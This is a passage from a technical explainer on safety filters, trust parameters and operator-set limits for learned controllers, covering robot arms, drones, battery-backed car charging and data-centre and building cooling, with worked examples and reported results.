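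Wilkinson and colleagues also filtered π0.5's commands in simulation, using a barrier function that covers the whole arm and whatever it is holding. They ran 400 episodes in each of four groups of tasks.

| Task group | Completed without filter | Completed with filter | Collision-free without filter | Collision-free with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied layout | 57.8% | 72.2% | 20.8% | 89.8% |
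| Varied command | 49.8% | 57.8% | 27.8% | 86.8% |
| Varied object | 49.5% | 39.0% | 26.8% | 94.2% |
| Several steps | 39.5% | 53.0% | 17.0% | 94.0% |
| All | 49.1% | 55.5% | 23.1% | 91.2% |

The filter raised task completion in three groups, because a collision can ruin a task, but lowered it by about ten points in the varied-object group. Wilkinson and colleagues observed that once the filter had pushed the arm off its path, the model sometimes tried to pick up an object that the filter would not let it touch. They also ran the system on a real Franka arm among obstacles and people, but present this as a demonstration and give no collision or success rates.

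### Accepting a command only if a safe continuation exists

A barrier function uses only the present state. A predictive safety filter calculates ahead. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe one that works as follows:

1. The filter looks for the command closest to the model's that has a safe continuation. This is a sequence of further commands that keeps every predicted state safe and ends where a known controller can keep the plant safe indefinitely.
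2. If it finds one, it sends the command and stores the continuation.
3. If it finds none, it sends the next command of the continuation it stored last.

Black-box Simplex, described in the section on the taxiing aircraft, also stores safe plans, but it replaces a rejected command instead of searching for a similar one.

Suppose each command sets the robot's speed for half a second, after which the robot can brake at 1 m/s². At speed *v* it needs *v*/2 + *v*²/2 metres to stop. When the robot is 2 m from a wall, the filter passes any speed up to 1.56 m/s and reduces a command of 2 m/s to 1.56 m/s. If the brakes were twice as strong, the filter would pass the 2 m/s command unchanged. The speed the model may command here depends on the brakes, so no one has to choose an α.

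Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, built a filter on the same principle for a Franka arm working next to people. The filter changes the arm's speed but never its path. Before each short movement, it checks that the arm could afterwards stop, still on its path, before anyone could get hurt. If the check fails, the arm carries out the last stopping movement that passed the check. They tested two kinds of learned policy: a diffusion policy trained for each task, and SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model. They did 30 runs per setting.

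| Task | Policy | Completed without filter | Completed with filter | Time in violation without filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks beside a person | Diffusion | 77% | 80% | 67% |
| Taking a block from a hand | Diffusion | 100% | 97% | 32% |
| Taking a block from a hand | SmolVLA | 77% | 80% | 41% |
| Putting a fork into a mouth | Diffusion | 63% | 63% | 85% |

Violations occurred in every run without the filter and in none with it. In the sorting task, a violation means that the arm was still moving when the person could have reached it. Violations do not necessarily involve injury or even contact. The measured feeding runs used a printed face with a hole for the mouth.

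Römer and colleagues also tried a barrier function in the sorting task. The arm completed 43% of runs, compared with 80% when the filter braked along the path. The barrier function pushed the arm sideways, away from the person and into positions absent from the policy's training data, and the policy often failed to recover. The smallest change to a command can therefore be more disruptive than a larger one. This fits the earlier result on drone separation in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, where the filter acted on a policy trained without it and could make only coarse corrections.

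An arm that brakes along its path can continue once a person's hand moves away, but a bottle that stays in the path blocks it permanently. Römer and colleagues leave such obstacles to future work. A barrier function can steer the arm around the bottle, which may explain why it reduced performance so little in Agarwal's tests.

### Replacing, projecting and masking unsafe actions

The same design choice arises while a model is still learning. In reinforcement learning, a policy learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards, so it will try dangerous actions unless something prevents it. Krasowski and colleagues compare three methods of prevention. Replacement substitutes a safe action for an unsafe one. Projection moves the unsafe action to the nearest safe one, as the barrier filters do. Masking lets the policy choose only from safe actions.

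The table shows each method applied to the robot when it is 0.5 m from the wall and α is 1. The motors can produce any speed from −2 to 2 m/s, where a positive speed is towards the wall, so the safe range is −2 to 0.5 m/s.

| Policy's action | Replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | random value from −2 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 m/s | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| −2 m/s | −2 | −2 | −0.5 |

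The masking column uses the group's own formula for continuous actions, which shrinks the full range of actions to fit inside the safe range. Both ranges must have the same centre, so the formula allows only actions from −0.5 to 0.5. This excludes a fast retreat, which is the safest action.

Krasowski and colleagues tested the methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and holding a small drone steady. They used five learning algorithms and trained each ten times from different random starting points. All three methods prevented every safety violation, while the unprotected policies still committed some after training had settled. On the drone task, replacement with a random safe action earned the highest average reward and intervened less often than projection. (The paper measures masking's interventions differently, so that rate isn't directly comparable.)

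Deducting some reward whenever the safety method intervened worked better still. It gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions with both replacement and projection, and the average reward exceeded that of the unprotected policies. The deduction signals to a policy that the filter changed its command, information that π0.5 lacked in Agarwal's tests.

These results cover learning on two simple tasks, so they don't show that replacement is best for a finished model. A random safe action helps a learning policy explore, but on a working robot it could interrupt the task. Projection puts corrected commands exactly on the limit, where a small calculation error can make them unsafe.

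### What the guarantee depends on

The proof that *h* stays positive assumes that the robot responds as the filter's equations predict, but a real robot takes time to reach a commanded speed. In the simulations in *Aero-VPA* (Lee, 2026), a drone did not respond for 0.24 seconds after a new command and then approached the new speed with a lag of half a second.

The lag alone can make the robot hit the wall even when every command obeys the wall rule. Suppose the robot is 2 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, α is 1, and the model always commands the highest speed allowed. The filter lowers that speed as the distance shrinks, but the robot's speed trails half a second behind the command, so it hits the wall after 1.6 seconds at 0.4 m/s. With an α of 0.5 and a starting speed of 1 m/s, it doesn't hit the wall. A designer who ignores the lag could easily choose an α twice as high as it should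 be.

The actuator must also be strong enough to slow the robot as quickly as the filter requires. A robot that follows the wall rule at its limit must decelerate at α times its speed. At 2 m/s with an α of 4, this is 8 m/s², which many robots can't produce. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) treats this problem for drones whose commands are accelerations. An acceleration doesn't immediately change the distance to an obstacle, so the filter's rule must also take speed into account.

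Sometimes no command satisfies the rule. If a person walks at 1.5 m/s towards a robot that can retreat at only 1 m/s, the gap shrinks at 0.5 m/s even when the robot retreats at full speed. With an α of 1, the rule forbids this once the gap is under half a metre. Agarwal's software then carries out the model's original command, so the filter stops protecting the person when the danger is greatest. Filters that store a safe stop can use it instead, which is better, although the person may still walk into the stopped robot.

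A filter also protects only against what its designers described as unsafe. Agarwal's ellipsoids leave out the elbow and upper arm. When Wilkinson and colleagues left the object in the gripper out of their calculation, the share of runs without a collision fell from 91.2% to 76.7%. In one set of 624 runs, Agarwal's filter guarded the wrong object six times because the second model made the same naming error each time.

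The opposite error is to forbid contact that the task requires. A robot can't take a block from a person's hand without coming close enough to touch the hand. Römer and colleagues allow contact below an energy limit: 0.265 joules for a hand that can move away, 0.014 for a hand that the robot could trap, and 0.001 near an eye. If the arm's effective moving mass is 2 kg, these limits correspond to speeds of about 0.5, 0.12 and 0.03 m/s.

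### When perception is wrong or under attack

The filter calculates *h* from an estimate of where things are. Agarwal measured the effect of a poor estimate by simulating an obstacle that moves 300 mm during the run.

| Information about the obstacle | Runs with a collision | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 46.0% | 67.6% |
| Position measured once, at the start | 30.3% | 58.8% |
| Position tracked by camera | 22.4% | 64.6% |
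| Exact shape and movement | 18.4% | 65.9% |

The outdated position was worse than tracking on both counts, because the filter failed to guard the obstacle and blocked free space. In a separate test, the filter lost almost three-quarters of its benefit when the obstacle had moved 50 mm from its estimated position, which is about the typical error of the camera tracking.

Collisions still occurred in 18.4% of runs with exact information, so perception was not the only cause. The filter updates its commands only 20 times a second, its equations only approximate how the arm's links move, and parts of the arm have no protection.

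A camera also cannot detect obstacles outside its field of view. The camera on Lee's drone had a 73-degree field of view, and between 26% and 36% of the learned policies' decisions moved the drone in a direction where the camera provided no usable depth. The drone crashed 11 times in a pilot test of an early version of Lee's filter. The filter was flying the drone in ten of those crashes, and most of the collisions were with obstacles beside or behind the camera.

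Attackers can cause such errors deliberately. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot safety, describes how false laser signals can hide obstacles from a lidar and how false satellite signals can shift a robot's estimated position. Either can lead to a collision. If an attack adds 1 m to the measured distance from the wall, a filter with an α of 1 still allows the robot to hit the wall at up to 1 m/s.

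The filter can't detect this attack from the model's commands, which may be reasonable for the false position. A separate sensor might expose the attack, but on Agarwal's arm one camera supplied both the model and the filter. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) links the two more closely by using the model's attention, the parts of the image it gives most weight, to guide the filter. This avoids some computation, but an image that misdirects the model could also mislead the filter.

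### Margins for error and their cost

The usual remedy is to build the largest expected error into the rule. If the distance to the wall may be wrong by 0.2 m, the filter subtracts 0.2 m before applying α. The top speed at 2 m falls only slightly, from 2 to 1.8 m/s, but the robot can no longer work within 0.2 m of the wall. The margin also fully protects only against errors up to the size the designer assumed, and an attacker can choose a larger one.

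When a robot works near people, most of its safety margin allows for how a person might move. Römer and colleagues account for sensor error, sensor delay and the fastest movement a person could make. Suppose a hand can move at 2 m/s, the arm needs 0.2 seconds to stop, and the sensor readings arrive 0.05 seconds late with an error of 2 cm. The arm must then begin to stop when the hand is 52 cm away, plus the distance the arm covers in that time. Only 2 cm of this allows for measurement error, so a more accurate sensor would help far less than a faster stop.

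Reducing the margin around obstacles can take so much computation that the filter needs another margin to cover their movement during the delay. Wilkinson and colleagues divide the space around the arm into a grid and enlarge obstacles to cover the gaps between the points they check, so a finer grid allows a smaller margin. The whole calculation takes 6.5 milliseconds with a spacing of 3 cm and 262 milliseconds with a spacing of 1 cm. In 262 milliseconds, an obstacle moving at 1 m/s travels 26 cm. They therefore use the fine grid only around the task and the coarse one elsewhere, which takes 8.5 milliseconds.

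Lee's revised filter keeps a record of obstacles for 15 seconds after the camera last detected them, and it limits the drone's speed in directions the camera doesn't cover. In 180 simulated forest flights with the first successful policy, the share of flights that crashed fell from 72.2% to 22.2%, and the share completed rose from 21.1% to 52.2%. The share that ran out of time also rose, from 2.8% to 23.3%, but running out of time is much better than crashing if the drone can land safely.

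Comparing a robot's performance with the filter on and off can miss some of the performance lost by adding the filter. In simulations by Römer and colleagues, a policy completed 91% of tasks with its original controller. The filter works on joint movements, so they had to convert the policy's commands, and completion fell to 70% even with the filter off. They suspect small errors in the conversion. Turning on the version of the filter that forbids contact lowered completion only to 69%. On the real arm, the policies produced joint movements directly, so they didn't need this conversion. A designer who does need one should use the robot's performance before any changes for the filter as the baseline.

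## Battery-backed car charging: weighting a prediction by how far it is trusted

A trust parameter scales down a model's influence at every step, whereas a safety filter changes only the dangerous commands. Li and colleagues tested a trust parameter in 2021 on a simulated charging station for electric cars, where each charger has its own battery. Cars take energy from the battery, and the controller refills it from the grid to keep it near a nominal level without buying too much at once. The controller must choose how much to buy before the arrivals are known. A forecast lets it charge the battery in advance, but if the expected car doesn't come, the battery ends up too full.

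### Consistency, robustness and the skier's problem

Li and colleagues judge the controller by two bounds on its cost relative to the optimum with full foresight. Consistency is the bound when the predictions are perfect, and robustness is the bound when they may be arbitrarily bad. A controller with a consistency of 1.1 and a robustness of 4 costs at most 10% more than the optimum when the predictions are perfect, and at most four times the optimum however bad they are.

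A problem called ski rental shows how the two trade off. A skier doesn't know how long the season will last and must decide when to stop renting skis and buy a pair for £100. Without a forecast, the best fixed rule is to buy once the rent paid reaches £100, which never costs more than twice the optimum. Li and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Manish Purohit and others, who used a forecast to achieve a consistency of 1 + λ and a robustness of 1 + 1/λ. (Here a smaller λ means more trust, the opposite of its meaning in the rest of this section.)

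If the forecast is for a long season, the skier buys after paying λ × £100 in rent. With λ at 0.5, the total is £150. If the season is long, buying on the first day would have cost £100, so the ratio is 1.5. If the season ends just after the purchase, renting throughout would have cost £50, so the ratio is 3. Lowering λ to 0.1 improves the first ratio, the consistency, to 1.1 but worsens the second, the robustness, to 11.

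### The control law

In the charging station, the trusted controller is an ordinary feedback controller, whose command is proportional to the plant's deviation from its target. The model forecasts disturbances, such as the energy that cars will take. Li and colleagues' controller combines the two:

command = −*K* × deviation − λ × correction for the forecast disturbances

*K* is the feedback gain. When λ is 0, the controller ignores the forecasts, and when λ is 1, it issues the command that would be optimal if the forecasts were correct.

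In the simplest case, a command *u* and a disturbance *w* change a single state *x* to *x* + *u* + *w*, and each step costs *x*² + *u*². In the paper's notation, *A* = *B* = *Q* = *R* = 1. The total future cost of a deviation of 1 under feedback alone, *P*, satisfies *P*² = *P* + 1, so *P* is about 1.618 and the gain *K* = *P*/(1 + *P*) is about 0.618. The full correction is 0.618 times the next forecast disturbance, plus smaller multiples of later ones, because the controller still has time to deal with those.

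Suppose the deviation is zero, the next disturbance is 1 and no others follow. The ideal correction is 0.62. If the model forecasts 10, full trust produces a correction of 6.18, and a λ of 0.2 produces 1.24. For a forecast *f*, the total cost is 0.618 + (1 − λ*f*)², where 0.618 is the optimum. The table gives the cost divided by the optimum.

| λ | Forecast of 1 (correct) | Forecast of 10 | Forecast of −10 |
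|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 15.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 26.9 | 59.2 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 132 | 197 |

At a λ of 0.2, the forecast of 10 does no more harm than ignoring the model, because the correction overshoots by as much as making no correction would undershoot. A forecast with the wrong sign is worse, since it pushes the plant in the same direction as the disturbance. The low weight also gives up almost two-thirds of the saving that a correct forecast offers.

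### What the bound guarantees

Li and colleagues prove two limits on the cost ratio. Both always hold, so the lower one applies. One is useful when the forecasts are fairly good:

cost ratio ≤ 1 + 2‖*H*‖ × (λ²ε/OPT + (1 − λ)²/*C*)

OPT is the optimal cost, ε is the total squared forecast error weighted by its effect on the plant, and ‖*H*‖ and *C* are constants that depend on the plant and the costs. The λ² term is the harm from acting on wrong forecasts, and the (1 − λ)² term is the benefit lost by not trusting them fully.

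This limit rises with the error, and Zhao and colleagues stress that a bound of this kind provides robustness only if it has a ceiling. The other limit supplies one:

cost ratio ≤ 1 + 2‖*H*‖ × (1/*C* + λ²*W*/OPT)

*W* is the total squared size of the forecasts, weighted in the same way. The term 1/*C* accounts for the loss from ignoring the forecasts, and the rest accounts for the harm from following forecasts that may be worthless.

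The ceiling depends on OPT, so it can be very high when disturbances are small. If the true disturbance in the example is 0.1 instead of 1, a forecast of 10 at a λ of 0.2 leads to a cost 585 times the optimum, but that cost is only 3.6, compared with 1.6 before. A designer should therefore check the absolute cost as well as the ratio.

A controller can also be poor despite good values for both ratios. Li and colleagues describe one that relies fully on the forecasts until their accumulated error passes a threshold, then stops using them permanently. If the threshold is tiny, the controller's consistency is 1, and over a long run its robustness approaches the best achievable without forecasts. But real forecasts always contain small errors, so this controller would stop using them almost immediately and gain almost nothing from them. Li and colleagues therefore prove limits that apply to every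 size of error.

### Learning the weight from past errors

The best λ depends on how good the forecasts are, which the designer may not know. Li and colleagues therefore also built a self-tuning version. At each step, it calculates which λ would have worked best so far and uses that. If one ignores effects that carry over between steps, the calculation is

λ = sum of (forecast × actual disturbance) / sum of (forecast²)

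If every forecast is ten times too large, this gives a λ of 0.1, which corrects the forecasts exactly. If the forecasts are unrelated to what happens, λ ends up near zero.

The bound for this version is

cost ratio ≤ 1 + 2‖*H*‖ε/(OPT + *C*ε) + a term for variation

As the forecast error grows, the middle term levels off at 2‖*H*‖/*C*. The last term grows with how much the disturbances and forecasts change over the run, so the guarantee is strongest in steady conditions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it is loose when conditions vary a lot.

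### The charging and robot-tracking tests

The charging test penalizes a deviation in the battery's level ten times as heavily as the same amount of energy bought from the grid, which raises *K* to about 0.92. If the model forecasts a car that needs 5 kWh, a controller set to full trust adds 4.6 kWh to the battery beforehand, so the level ends up 0.4 kWh too low, rather than 5 kWh too low with no trust. For a single car due at the next step, ignoring a correct forecast makes the total penalty about 12 times the lowest possible.

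In a second test, a robot followed an unknown path. The controller received each new position only just before it had to adjust the robot's velocity, and the model forecast the path's movements.

| | Invented charging data | Recorded charging data | Robot tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | 10 chargers | 52 chargers | 1 robot |
| Steps | 240 | 240 | 200 |
| Disturbances | 5 kWh per car, about one car every 5 steps | demand on 1 November 2018 | path movements of up to about 0.84 a step |
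| Random forecast error | standard deviation up to 3.2 kWh | standard deviation up to 3.2 kWh | average up to 5 |

With a fixed λ, the cost ratio rose in proportion to ε in the robot test and in the charging test that used invented data. In both charging tests, the self-tuning controller performed nearly as well as the best fixed λ for each level of error, without knowing that level in advance. It did the same in the robot test when the errors were small, and stayed close to the best fixed values of λ when they were large. The robot also converged to its path at all three error levels that Li and colleagues plotted. At the largest, the average error was about six times the path's biggest movement. They present the cost ratios as curves without listing values.

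These tests were less severe than the conditions the theory covers. Li and colleagues ran each error level five times and reported the run with the highest cost, but the worst of five random runs is much milder than a deliberate attack. The errors also came from the same distribution throughout each run, so the tests did not include a model that works well and then fails.

### Why a cost guarantee does not protect the battery

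Suppose the battery has room for only 3 kWh above its nominal level. If the model forecasts a car that needs 5 kWh and the car never arrives, fully trusting the forecast (λ = 1) overfills the battery by 1.6 kWh. Lowering λ to 0.65 would narrowly avoid this, but a false forecast of 50 kWh would overfill the battery even at a λ of 0.2.

A bound on the cost ratio doesn't prevent the controller from overfilling the battery, because it applies to the total over the whole run. If a car needing 5 kWh arrives every fifth step and all arrivals are known in advance, the optimal cost for one charger over 240 steps is about 101. A guarantee of at most three times the optimum therefore allows about 200 more. A single deviation of 13 kWh adds 169 to the cost, or about 200 including the energy bought and the later correction, so the controller could overfill the battery by 10 kWh and still meet the guarantee.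 Li and colleagues' controller enforces no limit on the battery's level, so a real station would need a separate one.

### A model that earns trust and then fails

Self-tuning also responds slowly when a previously accurate model starts to fail, as the simplified formula for λ shows. Suppose the disturbance is always 1 and the model forecasts it correctly 100 times, so λ is 1. The model then forecasts −1 every time. After ten wrong forecasts λ is still 0.82, and it takes 100 to reach zero. A longer run of correct forecasts would delay the response further.

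Larger errors reduce λ faster because the formula squares the forecasts. If the failed model forecasts 10 instead, λ drops to 0.55 after one error and to about 0.33 after three. But the controller still follows the first wrong forecast at full weight, which in the table leads to a cost 132 times the optimum. GlucOS's running budget limits the effect of even the first error, however good the model's record is.

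### How blending two good controllers can fail

In the charging test, the model only supplies forecasts, and the feedback part of the command is the same whatever λ is. But blending the commands of two complete controllers in the same way can make a plant unstable even if each controller alone would stabilise it, as Li, Yang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Equipping Black-Box Policies with Model-Based Advice for Stable Nonlinear Control*. Their theorem covers plants with at least two states, all of which the actuators can move independently. For any weight between 0 and 1, and almost any linear controller, there is a second stabilising controller that makes the blend unstable.

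For example, a plant might have two deviations, *x* and *y*, which both start at 1. Under the trusted controller, the next *x* is 4*y* and the next *y* is 0. Under the model, the next *x* is 0 and the next *y* is 4*x*.

| Controller | Start | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted controller | (1, 1) | (4, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Model | (1, 1) | (0, 4) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
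| Equal blend | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (4, 4) | (8, 8) |

Each controller removes one deviation at once and the other a step later. The blend only half-removes each, and what remains of each keeps adding to the other. Even at a low weight of λ = 0.1, the deviations grow by an average of 20% a step. If the two controllers take turns instead, the larger deviation quadruples at every step.

Li and colleagues' remedy is a weight that starts at 1 and drops by at least a fixed amount at each step until the plant reaches its target or the weight reaches zero. Once the weight reaches zero, the trusted controller alone brings the plant to its target. The proof requires the plant to be close enough to the linear approximation that engineers used to design the trusted controller.

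The plant can still deviate a lot before it settles. The next table shows the remedy applied to the same example, with the weight falling by only the minimum each time.

| Minimum drop in λ per step | Largest deviation | Steps until both deviations are zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 24 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 380 | 11 |

A slow reduction keeps a good model in use longer but gives a bad combination more time to do harm. The stability guarantee holds in all three rows, although a deviation of 380 would destroy most plants.

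The remedy is also better suited to a plant that has to recover from one upset than to one that runs continuously. At a busy charging station, new cars keep disturbing the batteries, so the weight would reach zero and the model would never contribute again. A designer could reset the weight from time to time, but would then have to show that repeated resets are safe, and the MCAS case illustrates why.

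Li and colleagues tested the method on real charging records, using a controller trained on data from May to August 2019. The pandemic later changed when people charged their cars. The table gives average total rewards, where higher is better.

| Test period | Learned controller alone | With falling weight | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| September–December 2019 | 1,602 | 1,489 | −7% |
| February–May 2020 | 766 | 840 | +10% |
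| May–August 2021 | 1,540 | 1,951 | +27% |

The method lost 7% when the model suited the conditions and gained up to 27% when it didn't. But the paper gives no average for the trusted controller alone, so the model may have contributed little to the 2021 result.

### Combining a trust parameter with hard limits

*Beyond Black-Box Advice* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2023) studies controllers that receive only a recommended command from the model. It finds that the bound on lost benefit grows in proportion to (1 − λ)γ and the bound on added risk in proportion to λγ, where γ is the size of the largest permitted command. No method of the kind studied can improve on both bounds. A tighter cap on commands lowers γ and so shrinks both bounds, but the optimum used for comparison obeys the same cap, so the bounds leave out any benefit lost to the cap itself.

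If the model also outputs an estimate of the total future cost of each command, the controller can adjust its trust in the model as it runs, and the trade-off almost disappears. In theory, the controller achieves a consistency of 1, and over a long run its robustness approaches that of the trusted controller. These guarantees apply to expected costs, so they don't limit the harm in any single run.

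*Learning-Augmented Control* (Li, 2025) builds hard limits into the calculation. Its controller first blends the model's forecast with a nominal one, such as zero disturbance. It then uses model predictive control to find the command that minimizes its objective while keeping both the command and the predicted states within fixed limits. Because it blends forecasts instead of commands, it avoids mixing two feedback controllers.

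It also updates λ differently, correcting an earlier value of λ using the error of a single past forecast, so a long record of good forecasts doesn't slow the response. With the learning rate and five-step delay from Li's tests, and the same simplification as before, λ would fall from 1 to zero within 35 steps of the model starting to forecast −1 instead of 1. The delay exists because each forecast covers five steps, and its error can't be measured until they have passed. For the first five steps after a failure, λ therefore stays at 1, which gives the model full trust.

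Li did test a model that fails after a good start. In a 200-step simulation of a robot following a path, the forecasts were perfect in the first and last thirds. In the middle third, a simulated attack added large errors to them on two of every five steps. An ordinary predictive controller that relied on the forecasts became unstable. Li's controller cut λ, the weight it gives the forecasts, to nearly zero and had the lowest total cost of the four controllers he compared, including one that ignored the forecasts. Li's controller needs accurate measurements of the disturbances to check the forecasts, so a faulty or tampered meter could cause it to set λ wrongly.

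Li proves that his controller always keeps the plant within its limits, but the proof makes the strong assumption that any command that is safe for one possible disturbance is safe for all of them. The assumption fails for the battery with 3 kWh of room, because adding 4.6 kWh in advance is safe only if the car comes.

A designer can fix this by checking each command against every demand that could occur, including none, and using the forecast only to choose among the commands that pass. Starting from its nominal level, the battery could then take at most 3 kWh in advance, however large the forecast or λ. If a 5 kWh car arrives, the cost is 5.3, compared with 2.3 for the unrestricted optimum and 27.3 with no forecast. The hard limit therefore keeps 88% of the forecast's benefit and prevents overfilling even when the forecast is completely wrong.

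## Data-centre cooling and a chemical plant: limits set by operators

Operators can limit a learned model by approving each command before it takes effect, or by setting a range within which the model may act on its own. Google began by approving each command when it used a model to cool its data centres, and later let the model act within a set range. Later systems in commercial buildings and chemical plants also act directly, within set limits. Cooling is fairly low-risk, because temperatures change over minutes and a failure mainly threatens equipment and comfort. A failure at a chemical plant can injure people, so operators there also keep older safety systems that work independently of the model.

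### From advice to direct control at Google

In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind developed a learned system that recommended settings for fans, ventilation and other cooling equipment. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), data-centre managers decided whether to follow its recommendations, and the energy used for cooling fell by around 40%. DeepMind announced the same figure.

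Requiring an operator's approval is a strict limit, because a bad recommendation has no effect until someone carries it out, but it also takes a lot of work. Gamble and Gao (2018) describe the change to direct control in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. They report that operators had learned useful practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment. However, carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and the operators asked whether Google could achieve similar savings without the manual work.

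The system that Google announced in August 2018 chooses a new set of commands every five minutes, or 288 times a day. An operator who spent one minute checking each set would need almost five hours a day.

Approval also works only if the operator can tell a bad command from a good one. In winter, the model made the cooling water colder than normal, which sounds wasteful but reduced the energy needed for cooling. An operator judging by habit might reject such a command. After seeing hundreds of good recommendations, an operator might also approve a bad one without looking closely.

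Under direct control, each five-minute cycle has these steps:

1. Software in the cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of commands would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The software discards commands that break the operators' safety constraints, and commands in which the model has low confidence.
4. It sends the remaining command with the lowest predicted energy use to the data centre.
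5. The local control system checks this command against its own constraints before carrying it out.

Operators can turn off AI control at any time, and the site's conventional rules then take over as the trusted controller. If the AI system violates a safety constraint, control automatically switches to a neutral state. The transfer is gradual to avoid sudden changes in the equipment's settings.

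The local check catches faults that the cloud check would miss. If operators allow a water temperature of 5 to 12 °C, and a bug or an attacker changes a command from 8 to 30 °C after the cloud check, the local system still rejects it. As with openpilot's caps, neither check would stop a wrong command within the range, such as 12 °C when the servers need colder water. The confidence test might stop it, but that test relies on the model's estimate of its own uncertainty.

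### What Google gave up for safety

Over nine months, the improvement in energy used per unit of cooling grew from 12% to around 30%, compared with performance before AI control. Gamble and Gao attribute this growth to an increase in training data from roughly 12 million examples to over 80 million. They do not compare the system with conventional control over the same period, so changes in equipment or workload may also have contributed.

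Google deliberately kept the system within a narrower operating range than it could have used. Gamble and Gao acknowledge that this trades some energy savings for safety and reliability, and Google planned to widen the range as the technology matured. They don't estimate the lost savings, and the gap between the earlier 40% and the later 30% isn't an estimate of them, because the figures come from different systems and may have different baselines.

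Google could estimate the savings lost to the limit by comparing the model's predictions for the best command inside the range and the best command in a slightly wider one. If the model predicts 700 kW within the current range and 665 kW within the wider one, widening the range would save an estimated 5% at that moment. The estimate becomes less reliable as the wider range extends beyond the training data, which is also why a narrow range is safer.

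### A trial in two commercial buildings

Google and DeepMind later adapted the method with Trane, a company that provides building management systems. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) report the results in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. They tested the learned controller, BCOOLER, at a plant that cools several university buildings and in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. BCOOLER chose up to 12 settings, such as the temperature of the chilled water and the number of pumps running. Conventional controllers then adjusted the equipment to match.

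The trusted controller was Trane's rule-based program. In each three-month trial, the two controllers ran the plant on alternate days. Luo and colleagues discarded the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the other site. These trials are stronger evidence than Google's comparison with the past. The engineers had tuned the rule-based program beforehand, so the gain over an ordinary one would probably be larger. BCOOLER saved less in hot weather, perhaps because the equipment was then running near its capacity, which left few choices.

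*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the trials as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. It doesn't count Google's data centres as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning, although Luo and colleagues describe BCOOLER's core algorithm as similar to the one used there.

BCOOLER's commands had to satisfy 59 constraints, and the resulting measurements had to satisfy another 24. Every five minutes, it generated about 100,000 combinations of settings that met the 59 command constraints. Ten neural networks then predicted the energy use and the 24 measurements over the next 15 minutes. BCOOLER rejected a combination if the average of the ten predictions plus their standard deviation exceeded a limit. From the rest, it normally chose the combination with the lowest sum of average predicted energy use and standard deviation.

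The table shows how this works for three invented commands when the water may not exceed 45 °F (7 °C).

| Command | Predicted power | Predicted water temperature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 ± 10 kW | 44.2 ± 0.3 °F | chosen, with a score of 510 |
| B | 470 ± 15 kW | 44.6 ± 0.7 °F | rejected, because 45.3 exceeds 45 |
| C | 480 ± 40 kW | 44.0 ± 0.5 °F | allowed, but its score is 520 |

If the average predictions for B are right, the cautious choice of A uses 30 kW more than B would, which is 6% of A's power use. In 5% of its decisions, about 14 a day, BCOOLER instead picked at random from the allowed commands, favouring promising ones for which the networks' predictions differed. This gave it new data to learn from.

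The constraints on commands always held, because software can check a command directly, but the constraints on measurements held only if the predictions were right. The ten networks can all make the same error, so they don't always disagree when a prediction is wrong. Luo and colleagues permitted small violations of the measurement constraints, and in one of the trials BCOOLER met them about as often as the rule-based program did.

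Other safeguards were outside the model. The building's management system accepted BCOOLER's commands only after an operator turned on a switch, and it checked each command and could alter it. Control returned to the rule-based program if BCOOLER broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance or found no allowed command. Staff on either side could also turn BCOOLER off, and Trane then had to turn it back on by hand.

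### Conflicting constraints and a model that ignored its commands

Building managers can easily judge whether a particular situation is acceptable, but they had never needed to write all their rules as formulas. Some of the resulting constraints conflicted and at some steps left BCOOLER with no permitted command. Others forbade settings that the rule-based program was using. Luo and colleagues found these by comparing the two programs' decisions, and worked with Trane to relax the constraints.

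Designers of other systems could use the same comparison as an easy test, by applying a proposed limit to the trusted controller's past commands. If the limit rejects a command, either the limit is needlessly tight or the trusted controller has been breaking a rule. The test can't find limits that are too loose. Finding those requires deliberately bad commands, like the hardovers that NASA simulated for the F-15.

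The training data caused a less obvious problem. The rule-based program had kept many settings constant, so its records contained little information about what happens when those settings change. Networks trained on these records predicted well from the weather and the cooling load, but their predictions often didn't change with the commands. A model that predicts the same water temperature for every command can't be used to enforce a limit, because the software will reject either all the commands or none.

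The average prediction error didn't reveal the fault, so Luo and colleagues tested the model against known relationships. For example, two chillers use more energy than one at a low cooling load of 200 tons (about 700 kW of heat removed), but less at 800 tons. To improve the model, they cut its inputs from 176 measurements to 50. They also trained it only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, although the rule-based program had produced about ten times as much data.

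Inaccurate sensors caused another difficulty. In one example, a chiller's thermometer read 2 °F higher than the one in the shared supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which produced 45 °F in the pipe. Capping the setting at 45 °F would have made the water colder than necessary, at 43 °F. But if a technician corrected the chiller's thermometer, a setting of 47 °F would put the water 2 °F over the limit until the model adapted.

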